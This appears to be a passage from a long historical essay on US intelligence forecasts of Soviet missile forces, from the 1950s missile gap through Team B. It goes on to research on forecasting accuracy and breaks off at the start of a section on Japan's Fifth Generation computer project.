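As the bomber gap faded, a "missile gap" replaced it. Accounts differ on which document first projected 500 Soviet ICBMs, and by when. Garthoff cites a December 1957 estimate of 100 missiles by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. Kaplan cites an NIE of 12 November 1957 that projected 500 by the end of 1962, or a year earlier under a crash programme. An internal review from 1968, included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), also cites a December 1957 estimate but dates the 500 missiles to between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

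The December document clears up most of the confusion. The CIA (1957) and the other agencies expected up to ten prototype missiles to be ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles about a year after the prototypes were ready, and 500 two or at most three years after. That puts the 100 between mid-1959 and mid-1960 and the 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962. Garthoff and the 1968 reviewer each picked dates within those ranges, while Kaplan's later dates seem to come from the November estimate. A new NIE, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, replaced the December figures in August 1958.

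Another excerpt from the December estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*, defines a "substantial" capability as 500 missiles and calls the definition arbitrary. The estimate does not present 500 as the number of missiles the Soviet Union would build. The CIA (1959) later explained that its analysts lacked evidence about Soviet intentions, so they had used 100 and 500 as yardsticks for how fast the Soviet Union could produce and deploy missiles. Kaplan suspects that the Air Force carried the number 500 over from the bombers.

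It is therefore a little unfair to compare the 500 with the four launchers that existed in mid-1961. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* similarly argues that politicians compared what the Soviet Union could build with what the United States planned to build. The US defence secretary, Thomas Gates, first told Congress in January 1960 that it was getting an estimate of what the Soviet Union probably would do. That estimate, the NIE of February 1960, is a fairer test. It predicted 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, and even the lowest figure was 35 times the actual number.

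Analysts' earlier estimates were more accurate, even though they had less evidence. In three estimates between October 1954 and March 1957, they expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. The Soviet Union then tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. The CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* records that the agencies changed their forecast to an earlier date, between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The news was true and important, but it made the forecast worse because analysts took a successful launch as a sign of how soon factories, construction crews and trained troops could turn a rocket into a deployed weapon.

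### The pause in testing

By August 1958, the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests, and there had been none for some time. Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, had found that a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for use. So few tests made it seem unlikely that the Soviets would have ten working missiles by mid-1959, and even less likely that they would have 100 a year later.

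Thomas Lanphier, an assistant to Convair's president, noticed the contradiction. He told the head of the CIA that the agency must be missing tests, rather than concluding that the forecast was too high. A senator took up the complaint. An official search found no missing tests, and the searchers suspected that Lanphier's sources had counted launches of shorter-range missiles.

Testing stayed slower than expected. In November 1958, a panel of missile experts advising the CIA predicted 20 to 30 more tests by the following July. By late August 1959 there had been 15, and the panel concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace. In early 1960, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* described the programme as orderly, with 25 successful long-range firings in all.

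The other evidence was consistent with this. CIA analysts estimated that deploying 500 missiles would take up to half a million construction workers and many factories, but they found no sign of activity on that scale. In April 1960, a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. Later that year, analysts acknowledged in another State Department *National Intelligence Estimate* that they could not identify an operational launch site or any troops training to use the missiles.

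Analysts had reason to infer from the pause in testing that something was holding the programme back. According to Garthoff, the CIA, the Army and the Navy read it as a sign of unsolved problems, while the Air Force thought the Soviet Union had finished testing and begun deploying. But no one could have concluded from the pause alone that there would be only four launchers, because a developer may stop testing either to repair a fault or to wait for a better design. Soviet engineers also resumed testing the same missile in 1959, which the CIA history calls the strongest evidence analysts had that the missile would enter wide service.

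The agencies pushed back their dates and stopped describing a crash programme, but they still forecast a large force. According to the 1968 review, the estimators meant to adjust gradually and decided that the lack of firm evidence of deployment did not rule it out.

Whether that was reasonable depends on how much of the country they could see. Suppose the Soviet Union had 160 launchers in 20 groups of eight, scattered at random over the likely areas. If American photographs covered a tenth of those areas (an invented figure), the chance of missing every group would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so finding nothing would be only moderate evidence of a small force. If the photographs covered half, the chance would be 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. U-2 planes had photographed only parts of the country when their flights over it ended on 1 May 1960, after a missile brought one down.

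### How the estimate fell to 10 to 25

The first successful American reconnaissance satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, the analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had found five confirmed or possible launch complexes, and many of the suspected sites had turned out to be empty.

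They also had new evidence from the test range, where the Soviet Union began testing two new ICBMs in early 1961. A spy, Colonel Oleg Penkovsky of Soviet military intelligence, reported that spring that the ICBM force was practically nonexistent. His report wasn't conclusive on its own, but it agreed with the photographs.

In June 1961, the main US estimate of Soviet long-range ballistic missile launchers for that summer was 50 to 100. The National Intelligence Estimate of 21 September, published in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), lowered the figure to 10 to 25, with the Air Force dissenting.

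The estimators also explained why the force was so small. The first Soviet ICBM, which Americans called the SS-6, was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy widely. It weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed a huge launch installation, and used supercooled fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. The estimators concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had chosen to field only a few and wait for a smaller successor. One of the new missiles, the SS-7, used storable fuel and needed far fewer support facilities. Although the SS-6 was a poor weapon, it launched spacecraft for many years, including the ones that had alarmed Americans.

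The new estimate was still too high for 1961, when there were four launchers. For mid-1963 the estimators forecast 75 to 125, and the CIA history's count of 91 falls inside that range. The Soviet force later levelled off at 209, but more than half of those launchers must have entered service after mid-1963. The estimators gave no total for later years, though they thought the Soviet Union could add 100 to 150 launchers a year from about 1963. Adding one such year to the 91 gives 191 to 241, a range that includes 209, so the correction was about right for ICBMs.

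The analysts did less well on medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. Their estimate of 250 to 300 launchers at the time had a solid basis, because photographs showed about 200 launch pads in the western Soviet Union. But they expected the force to level off at 350 to 450, and it reached 709. By March 1963, analysts could see more sites and had correctly raised the forecast to between 700 and 750.

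### Khrushchev's boasts

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted Americans to overestimate his missile force. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and he boasted that its factories turned out missiles "like sausages". According to the Arms Control Association, when his son asked why he exaggerated, he answered that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

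The boasts worked for a while. In a June 1959 paper on Soviet missile statements, CIA analysts accepted the claim of mass production as fact. American politicians and military services that wanted bigger budgets also had reasons to repeat such claims.

In January 1960, the year after he bluffed about missiles, Khrushchev announced that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 members. The American estimate was 4,325,000, and some CIA analysts wondered whether he was telling the truth. When they asked the military services to justify their own figures in detail, the services often couldn't. The agencies then agreed that Khrushchev's number was "substantially correct". Analysts could tell his true claim about troops from his bluff about missiles only by checking each against other evidence.

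### When analysts guessed too low

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American analysts had put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953, and they repeated those dates in a memorandum of 20 September, three weeks after the test. They did not know how much Soviet spies had obtained from the American project. Some also doubted that another country could repeat what the Americans had done. Kaplan describes a naval intelligence official, Keith Brewer, who had worked at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory during the war and for years refused to believe that the Soviet test had happened.

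The surprise seems to have led other analysts to overestimate the Soviet arsenal. In April 1950, the CIA forecast 200 Soviet bombs by mid-1954, a figure Garthoff calls somewhat inflated, and in November the agencies raised it to 245. In August 1950, the CIA credited the Soviet Union with 25 bombs available for use against the United States, but the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons at the time.

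After overestimating Soviet missile numbers during the missile gap, analysts began to underestimate them. In October 1964, they expected the Soviets to have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1970, but there were 1,371. Their forecasts were accurate a year or two ahead, because launch sites took time to build and analysts could watch the work by satellite. Further ahead, they had to guess what Soviet leaders would decide.

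The analysts guessed that the Soviet Union wanted enough missiles to deter an attack and that a few hundred would do. In 1964 they wrote, without dissent, that it would not try to match the United States in total missiles and bombers. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack and had already decided on more than 1,000 ICBMs. Mirror-imaging had misled the analysts about tankers and medium bombers, but here it would have given them a better answer. Commentary in the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* adds that they did not recognise how much the Soviet leadership would sacrifice to equal or exceed the American force.

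According to the same commentary, the shortfall was about as many launchers as the earlier excess, but it was much smaller relative to the size of the force. The top of the 1964 range was about half the real number, while the bottom of the February 1960 range was 35 times the real number. The number of launchers can still be the better measure, because a government planning its defences has to deal with every missile it didn't expect.

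The buildup also damaged the estimators' reputation. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* describes how officials in the late 1960s lost confidence in the NIEs and began asking for competing analyses. That demand led to an outside panel called Team B in 1976. Garthoff links the low estimates to renewed alarm in the 1970s, when many Americans feared that improved Soviet missiles could destroy the US force on the ground. In each of these episodes, a large error in one direction came before an error in the other. Three episodes are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that analysts should be careful just after a surprise.

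Outsiders took much longer to understand the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then expanded its work on them, largely through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a leak, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The programme's scale became clear only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the work had continued after the treaty.

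Satellites were less useful for tracking biological weapons because a laboratory that makes them can look much like one that makes vaccines. Soviet officials misjudged their rival too. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that until he toured American sites in December 1991, he had believed the United States was running a secret programme of its own.

### What Soviet officials said afterwards

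Around the end of the Cold War, researchers for BDM, a Pentagon contractor, interviewed former Soviet commanders, military analysts and weapons officials about the years from 1965 to 1985. BDM completed the study in 1995, and Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published it in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

Nearly all the Soviet officials said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. They had studied satellite photographs of American missile silos, which seemed poorly protected and close together. Since such missiles might not survive an attack, the Soviet high command concluded that the United States must intend to fire them first. American analysts had often inferred Soviet aims from Soviet weapons in much the same way.

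The officials also said that Soviet leaders were frightened of nuclear war. A Defence Ministry study in 1968 found that the Soviet Union could not win one even if it struck first. A general who attended a 1972 exercise said that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, trembled when asked to press a button and checked with his defence minister that it was only a drill. The BDM researchers concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much fear of retaliation restrained Soviet leaders.

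In the interviews, Soviet officials said their country had sought more ICBMs than the United States, not just equality, because they thought the Americans were trying to stay ahead. The researchers also found that US officials had underestimated one danger. They had come to think the Soviet Union was unlikely to strike first if it saw an attack coming, but Soviet leaders kept that option open for years. In a crisis, a US government that believed the danger had passed might have provoked such a strike.

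Several officials also said that the arms industry, which had great influence under Brezhnev, delivered more missiles than the armed forces had requested and resisted cuts because they would cause unemployment. Their account may help explain why forecasts based on how many missiles Soviet strategy "required" failed, since those forecasts left out the industry's influence. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not persuaded that the industry had played such a large part.

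The people interviewed were recalling events from years earlier, and they had reasons to present themselves as cautious and to blame their colleagues in industry. Their testimony covers only 1965 onward, so it cannot explain why the Soviet Union built so few ICBMs before 1961.

### Gaps in the record

The later counts are imperfect. The launcher figures for the early 1960s come from American analysis of the Soviet programme. The CIA history gives four launchers in mid-1960, while the Arms Control Association says the Soviet Union had deployed two ICBMs by the end of that year. That difference hardly matters when judging an estimate of 140, but a similar uncertainty would matter for a closer forecast.

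The record also contains fewer independent tests than it seems to. The same office produced a new estimate of Soviet missiles nearly every year and often kept the assumptions behind the last one, so five low forecasts in a row during the 1960s are closer to one mistake than to five. The overestimates and underestimates may also be connected, since the overestimates encouraged an American buildup that Soviet leaders then tried to match.

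The bomber and missile gaps became famous because they caused public alarm, and John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. Garthoff lists other mistakes from the 1950s that never became public issues. Analysts underestimated military spending, early troop numbers, medium bombers and uranium production. They overestimated early nuclear weapons, submarines, aircraft carriers, fighters and later troop numbers. That makes four underestimates and five overestimates, a nearly even split.

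Overestimates may also be easier to discover. Once satellites had photographed enough of the Soviet Union, anyone with access to the pictures could see that the missiles in the estimates were not there. Analysts could not have used such pictures to correct the estimates of the biological weapons programme, and without defectors its size might have stayed secret for much longer.

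## Forecasters who had the same evidence

American analysts got Soviet missile numbers wrong partly because they had little evidence and partly because of what they assumed where evidence was missing. It helps to compare people who saw much the same reports, because any differences between their forecasts can't be due to the reports.

### Three views of one missile force

The agencies that contributed to the National Intelligence Estimates worked from largely the same information, so their dissents make a useful comparison. The table shows their forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers. The 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. The June 1961 figures come from the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September figures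 come from the estimate that the State Department published.

| Forecast made | For | Army and Navy | CIA | Air Force | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | mid-1961 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 4 |
| 1960 | mid-1963 | 200 | 400 | 700 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | "a few" | 50–100 | at least 120 | 4 |
| June 1961 | mid-1962 | 50–100 | 100–200 | 300 | 38 |
| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 550 | 91 |
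| September 1961 | mid-1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 | 4 |
| September 1961 | mid-1963 | 75–125 | 75–125 | 250 | 91 |

The Army and Navy made the closest estimates every time until September 1961, when they and the CIA agreed. But they had not always been sceptical. In the February 1960 estimate, also published by the State Department, they expected about 140 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, while the intelligence chiefs of the State Department and the Joint Staff expected nearer 200. This disagreement was small compared with the error they all shared.

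By August the Army and Navy had lowered their estimates to 50. All the agencies had just re-examined the evidence without identifying any operational launch sites, but they disagreed about what that meant. The Army's intelligence chief complained in a footnote that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Yet even the Army thought it prudent to assume for planning that the first Soviet ICBMs had been ready in January 1960, and it did not drop that assumption until 1961.

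The June 1961 estimate shows how much room the evidence left. Soviet engineers had recently built new launch pads at their test range, including a simplified pair that looked like a model for sites in the field. In the first four months of 1961 they fired ten ICBMs, more than in all of 1960, but only six reached the target area, whereas about 80% of earlier flights had succeeded. The CIA and its partners described three programmes that would fit these facts:

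- Soviet engineers had perfected the missile first and were only now developing the launch sites. In that case they had deployed almost nothing before 1961.
- They had developed missile and site together, and had been adding launchers steadily since early 1960. The new pads were for a modified or entirely new missile.
- They had built a few bulky sites early on and were about to build many simpler ones.

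Each view had a precedent in another Soviet weapons programme. The Army and Navy held a view close to the first, and the Air Force held one close to the second. The main estimate of 50 to 100 launchers was compatible with either the second or the third. Its drafters admitted relying on their "sense of the tempo" of the programme and on a guess about how much they had missed.

The Air Force disagreed about Soviet aims. Its intelligence chief believed that Soviet leaders sought world domination and needed clear military superiority to get it, so they would build as many missiles as they could, as soon as they could. He took their secrecy as a sign of how much they valued the programme. He counted 10 to 15 launch complexes in six areas, and had another 20 areas under study. If some of these turned out to be mistakes, he wrote, others would "undoubtedly" replace them. On that reasoning, finding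 no missiles at a suspected site could not lower his total. Satellite photographs did eventually change his estimate. By September he had cut his figure for mid-1961 from at least 120 to about 50, which was still the highest estimate.

The State Department's intelligence chief objected separately that the estimate should also give the largest force the evidence allowed. He thought the likely number was 75 to 125 and put the maximum at 200, which was still 50 times the true number. Without a maximum, he argued, a policymaker could not tell whether a much larger force was merely unlikely or could be ruled out. The request was sensible, and giving the likely and maximum figures separately would have prevented some of the confusion over the 500 missiles of 1957.

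### Whether interests predict errors

The ranking in the table is what we would expect if each service's estimates served its budget interests. The Air Force operated America's bombers and land-based ICBMs, so a large Soviet force strengthened its case for buying more of them. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for the same budget. The Arms Control Association points out that whenever an estimate gives a range, people can stress whichever end suits their politics.

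The forecasters' interests explain the ranking of their estimates better than the size of their errors. Neither the CIA nor the State Department had missiles to buy, yet the CIA's 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was more than 37 times too high, and the State Department's intelligence chief gave a higher estimate than the CIA in 1961. The Navy's interest is also hard to pin down. It was building submarines that carried missiles, and a big Soviet ICBM force able to destroy bombers and missiles on land would have been an excellent argument for them, so self-interest could have explained a high Navy estimate as well as a low one.

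The Air Force's estimates were not always the least accurate. In 1961 it expected the Soviet Union to keep about 200 heavy bombers through 1966, while the CIA expected a decline to about 100. Garthoff's later count of roughly 150 bombers and 50 tankers is closer to the Air Force figure, if it applies to those years.

The Air Force also forecast 1,450 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1966. That was far too many for 1966, but the Soviet Union had 1,371 by mid-1970. The Air Force's theory of Soviet ambition produced terrible forecasts for one or two years ahead but a fair idea of the scale a decade later. The Air Force doesn't deserve much credit for this, since it did not dissent in 1964 when the agencies wrote that the Soviet Union would not try to match the American force.

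The lower forecasts were also partly lucky. According to a 1963 State Department document, technical trouble, probably including changes to the new SS-7 missile, had interrupted the Soviet programme in 1962 and left a somewhat smaller force than analysts had expected. The document put the total at 105 to 120 operational launchers on 1 October 1963. Without the interruption, the estimate of 75 to 125 for that summer might have looked too low.

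### London and Washington

British analysts offer a comparison because they had no part in the American services' budget disputes. The two countries' analysts had pooled their information on Soviet rockets since the late 1940s, much of it from German engineers whom the Soviet Union had taken away after the war and later sent home. At a joint conference in 1949, they found no way to estimate how many missiles Soviet factories would produce over five years. By 1957 they had better sources, including radar that tracked test flights, but they still could not observe production directly, so any estimate had to rest largely on assumptions.

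Between 1957 and 1961, British analysts estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately than American analysts did, using very similar and perhaps identical raw intelligence. *Defence Intelligence and the Cold War*, a review in Reviews in History of Huw Dylan's history of Britain's Joint Intelligence Bureau, reports that Dylan credits the bureau with outperforming its American counterparts on the missile gap. But for most of that period, British estimates of medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could hit Britain, were poor.

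British and American forecasters probably started from different assumptions, and the British ones happened to suit the ICBM programme. If the British had simply been more skilled, they should have done well on both programmes. American forecasters assumed that a country able to deploy ICBMs steadily would do so. According to a 1961 paper published by the U.S. State Department, this was the mistake, because Soviet leaders had chosen to hold back their cumbersome first ICBM. An analyst who expected them to wait for a better missile would have forecast far fewer ICBMs from the same photographs.

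It would have been wrong to expect similar restraint with the shorter-range missiles, which were easier to deploy and which Soviet planners wanted in great numbers. American analysts also misjudged this force. In 1960 they calculated that the Soviet Union "required" about 250 launchers and forecast that the force would stop growing there. In September 1961 they conceded that Soviet planners apparently thought they needed more, but the analysts' new ceiling was again much too low. Caution about revising old figures slowed analysts in both countries.

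### Team B

In the 1970s the US government deliberately set up such a comparison. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed the intelligence estimates had been understating Soviet progress. In August 1975 its chairman, George Anderson, proposed to President Gerald Ford that outsiders analyse the same secret data in competition with the agencies. The CIA's director, William Colby, deflected the idea, but his successor, George Bush, accepted it in 1976.

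The outsiders became known as Team B, although there were three panels. According to Cahn's *How We Got Oversold on Overkill*, one studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, one studied the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs, and one, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategy and objectives. The third became famous. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), records that the panel was instructed to see whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates allowed. Because the panel was asked to argue one side, its work is a poor test of what a neutral reader would have concluded from the data.

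The panel mainly accused the estimators of mirror-imaging, that is, of assuming that Soviet leaders saw nuclear war as mutual suicide and nuclear weapons as a deterrent, as it said American officials did. It called this habit "perhaps the single gravest cause" of error about Soviet objectives. The panel started from Soviet doctrine and past conduct, and concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It also accused the estimators of concentrating on satellite and other technical data while neglecting what Soviet officials wrote, and of judging each weapon separately, so that they never assessed the build-up as a whole.

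The charge of mirror-imaging had some substance. In June 1961, when the estimators calculated how many launchers Soviet planners would need to hit various American targets, they acknowledged that they had to use American criteria for how much damage was enough. In that case, however, mirror-imaging helped make the estimate too high. Even when we know that analysts have projected their own thinking onto a rival, we can't tell from that alone whether their estimate is too high or too low. Team B replaced the American assumptions with the assumption that the Soviet Union was consistently ambitious.

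Later events mostly contradicted the panel. It expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and Cahn gives the actual number as 235. Diplomacy may account for part of the gap, because in 1979 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev promised not to raise production above 30 a year. The panel also found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, and took this as a hint that one might exist in a form that nobody could detect. Cahn, who had been an arms-control official under President Jimmy Carter, is hostile to the panel, but she also cites a three-year study by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditors, which found that officials had overestimated Soviet air defences.

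Team B did better than its reputation suggests on two points. It wrote that Soviet leaders were prepared to strike first if a nuclear war looked imminent, and former Soviet officials later confirmed in the BDM interviews that they had kept this option open. It also rejected the idea that Soviet weapons programmes were mainly a response to American ones. Soviet archives support this, although they suggest that the arms industry's momentum drove the programmes more than a plan for victory did.

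### How accurate the missiles were

The missile accuracy panel made a claim that researchers can now check against Soviet records. Accuracy mattered because American ICBMs sat in hardened underground silos, which a warhead could destroy only by landing very close. Analysts measured accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half the warheads fall.

In 1974 the Soviet Union began deploying missiles that each carried several warheads aimed at separate targets. The US agencies agreed that the missiles' circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half the warheads would be expected to land, was no better than about 470 metres. The Team B panel challenged this. The agencies resisted at first, but estimates after 1976 generally used about 400 metres. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) gives Soviet figures of 650 to 700 metres, found in the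 papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party leadership. The original estimate had overstated the missiles' accuracy, and the revision increased the error.

A standard formula shows why such differences matter. If a warhead destroys any silo within a distance r, its chance of success is

1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²).

If r is 400 metres (an invented figure) and two warheads arrive at each silo and work independently, they destroy it 36% of the time with a CEP of 700 metres, 63% with 470 metres and 75% with 400 metres. The revision after Team B added 12 percentage points to an estimate that was already 27 points too high.

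American analysts also overestimated the accuracy of the next versions of the missiles. They estimated a CEP of 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners worked with 350 to 430. The Soviet Union did not deploy missiles accurate to 220 metres until 1988. Podvig calculates that by 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the ability to destroy American silos that US intelligence had reported a decade earlier. Analysts also overestimated the strength of Soviet silos. They thought the silos could withstand pressures of 5,000 pounds per square inch or much more, but the records list none above 1,500.

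These errors supported the belief in a "window of vulnerability", a period in the early 1980s when a Soviet first strike could supposedly destroy nearly all American land-based missiles. In 1978 the agencies projected that by 1988 at most about 17 of 1,000 missiles would survive such a strike.

Podvig also uses the records to argue that the Soviet Union was not seeking a first strike. Its engineers spent heavily on stronger silos, mobile missiles and electronics that could survive radiation, and they dropped a guided warhead that would have been much more accurate. This argument is persuasive, but it is less firm than the evidence on what the missiles could do, because it infers intentions from weapons, the same kind of reasoning that misled both superpowers. Protected missiles would also be useful to a country that struck first and expected retaliation.

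### What the Senate found

In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examined how both sides had worked but declined to judge which was right. The committee considered an outside review legitimate and overdue. It found that Team B had made valid criticisms, especially on technical questions, where the panels and the agencies had a real exchange. It also agreed that the official estimate discussed Soviet objectives too briefly to be useful.

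The committee's main complaint was about the panel on objectives. The panel's members all held similar views, so the committee thought the result "predetermined". The panel spent much of its effort attacking old estimates when it was supposed to produce an alternative to the current one. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents, and somebody leaked a one-sided account to the press.

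The committee described the technical panels' exchange over missile accuracy as constructive, but the Soviet records show that it moved the estimate away from the truth. None of the participants had the Soviet test results, and good procedure could not make up for that.

Two senators defended Team B. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with past estimates if the purpose was to find out why those estimates had been misleading, just as a similar exercise in 1962 might have recruited sceptics of the missile gap. Malcolm Wallop said that nobody could judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate. He said that for ten years the estimators had predicted first that the Soviet Union would not match the American missile force, then that it would not greatly exceed it, and that they had been wrong each time.

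Wallop was right about the record, as the low ICBM forecasts of the mid-1960s show. A run of low estimates proves that the old assumptions were bad, but it doesn't justify adopting the opposite ones, and by 1976 the agencies had already begun to correct themselves. A third senator, Gary Hart, thought the exercise was a political effort to obtain a bleaker estimate, and objected that worst-case analysis should not replace a judgment of what was likely. Caspar Weinberger, defence secretary for most of the 1980s, still defended worst-case analysis in 1993, when Cahn's newspaper article quoted him as saying, "You should always use a worst-case analysis in this business."

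### Keeping score

Moynihan's test was predictive success, but for a long time nobody measured it systematically. Abbot Smith, a senior CIA estimator, tried to calculate how often the judgments in the National Intelligence Estimates proved correct, but gave up. *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, his paper on the problem, explains that nearly twenty years of estimates contained at least 25,000 judgments. Most were too easy to deserve credit. Many could never be checked, because they described what would follow from an event that did not happen. A forecast that something will "probably" happen, which Smith took to mean a chance of about 60 or 65%, is not simply wrong if it doesn't.

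Smith had more success with a narrower question, showing that the estimates had mostly foreseen important new Soviet weapons. In 1965, the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have missiles with separately aimed warheads between 1970 and 1975, and it deployed them in 1974. Smith admitted that it was harder to predict how many weapons the Soviet Union would decide to build, which involved a good deal of guesswork beyond two or three years.

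Later researchers avoided some of Smith's difficulties by attaching a number to each forecast. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what happened. They measured discrimination (whether analysts gave higher probabilities to the events that occurred) and calibration (whether events given a 70% chance occurred about 70% of the time). Both were very good. The forecasts accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in outcomes, and senior analysts did better than junior ones. The main fault was underconfidence, since analysts hedged more than their record justified, particularly on hard questions and on those that mattered most for policy.

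That is a much better record than the missile estimates would suggest. But the analysts had written their own forecasts in the course of their work, so Smith's worry about easy questions still partly applies. The study also could include only forecasts whose outcomes became known.

The Good Judgment Project was one of several university teams in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers forecast the same few hundred world events, rather than choosing their own questions. The usual measure was the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project randomly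 assigned people to receive probability training or not, and to work alone or in teams. Training and teamwork both improved accuracy, and grouping the best forecasters together, the "superforecasters", improved it further. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved scores by 6 to 11% in each year of the tournament.

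These amateurs did about as well as intelligence analysts with access to secrets when both groups used prediction markets, in which people trade on outcomes, so secret information gave no visible advantage on these questions. The amateurs are often said to have beaten the analysts by about 30%, but *Comparing Top Forecasters and Domain Experts* (Arb Research, 2022) traced much of that margin to the way the project combined its volunteers' forecasts.

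### Whether a method helps

Intelligence agencies have also tried to improve analysts' judgment by teaching techniques, the best known of which is the "analysis of competing hypotheses", devised by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The estimators of June 1961 did the first half of this informally with their three programmes, but still could not choose among them.

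Experiments have given the method little support. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to use it or to work as they liked. Those who had learned the method did not follow all its steps. There was mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour what one already believes), and it may have made judgments less consistent.

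Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, asked analysts to estimate the probability that a person belonged to each of four fictional tribes, given statistics about the tribes. The correct probabilities were known. Analysts who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses were slightly less accurate than those who used no method. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%.

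### From scored questions to secret programmes

Averaging works because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. It would have helped much less with the missile gap forecasts. The average of the three 1960 forecasts for mid-1961 is about 133 launchers, which is 33 times the actual number and less accurate than the Army and Navy forecast alone. All three groups had assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy its first ICBM in large numbers, and no method of combining their forecasts could have removed that shared assumption.

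Tournament questions also differ from the ones a government or a company asks about a rival's secret work. They have a deadline, usually within a year, and an answer everyone can see. Forecasters learn from their results, and past elections or ceasefires give them a rough starting probability. An analyst judging a hidden programme may wait decades for the answer, as the missile-accuracy panel did, and the rival may be trying to mislead. The studies are good evidence that trained people who give numerical probabilities and revise them can forecast visible events over a few months. This supports asking smaller questions with visible answers, such as whether a rival will open a data centre by June. The studies provide little evidence on whether the same people could tell what the rival is building inside it.

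Skill at such questions has not carried over well to AI even where the results are public. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts about future technology, and in 2025 it scored the early answers in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. On four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given an average probability of about 10% to the results that occurred, and the experts about 25%. An AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the typical superforecaster had expected in 2035 and the typical expert in 2030.

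## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the foreign response

Soviet secrecy caused many of the errors in the missile estimates, but analysts can also misjudge a rival that hides almost nothing. In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) invited foreign researchers to a conference in Tokyo and described its plan for a computer that would reason with stored knowledge. MITI had consulted Western experts while drafting the plan. Even so, prominent Americans warned that Japan was about to take over the world's computer industry, and Western governments responded by spending several times what Japan spent on the project.

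Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993) relays the official account of how the project began. A committee met more than a hundred times between 1979 and 1981. Japanese computer makers had largely caught up with foreign ones, and MITI wanted its next project to produce original science. Officials called the machine the "fifth generation" because engineers counted four earlier generations by their components, from vacuum tubes to dense chips.

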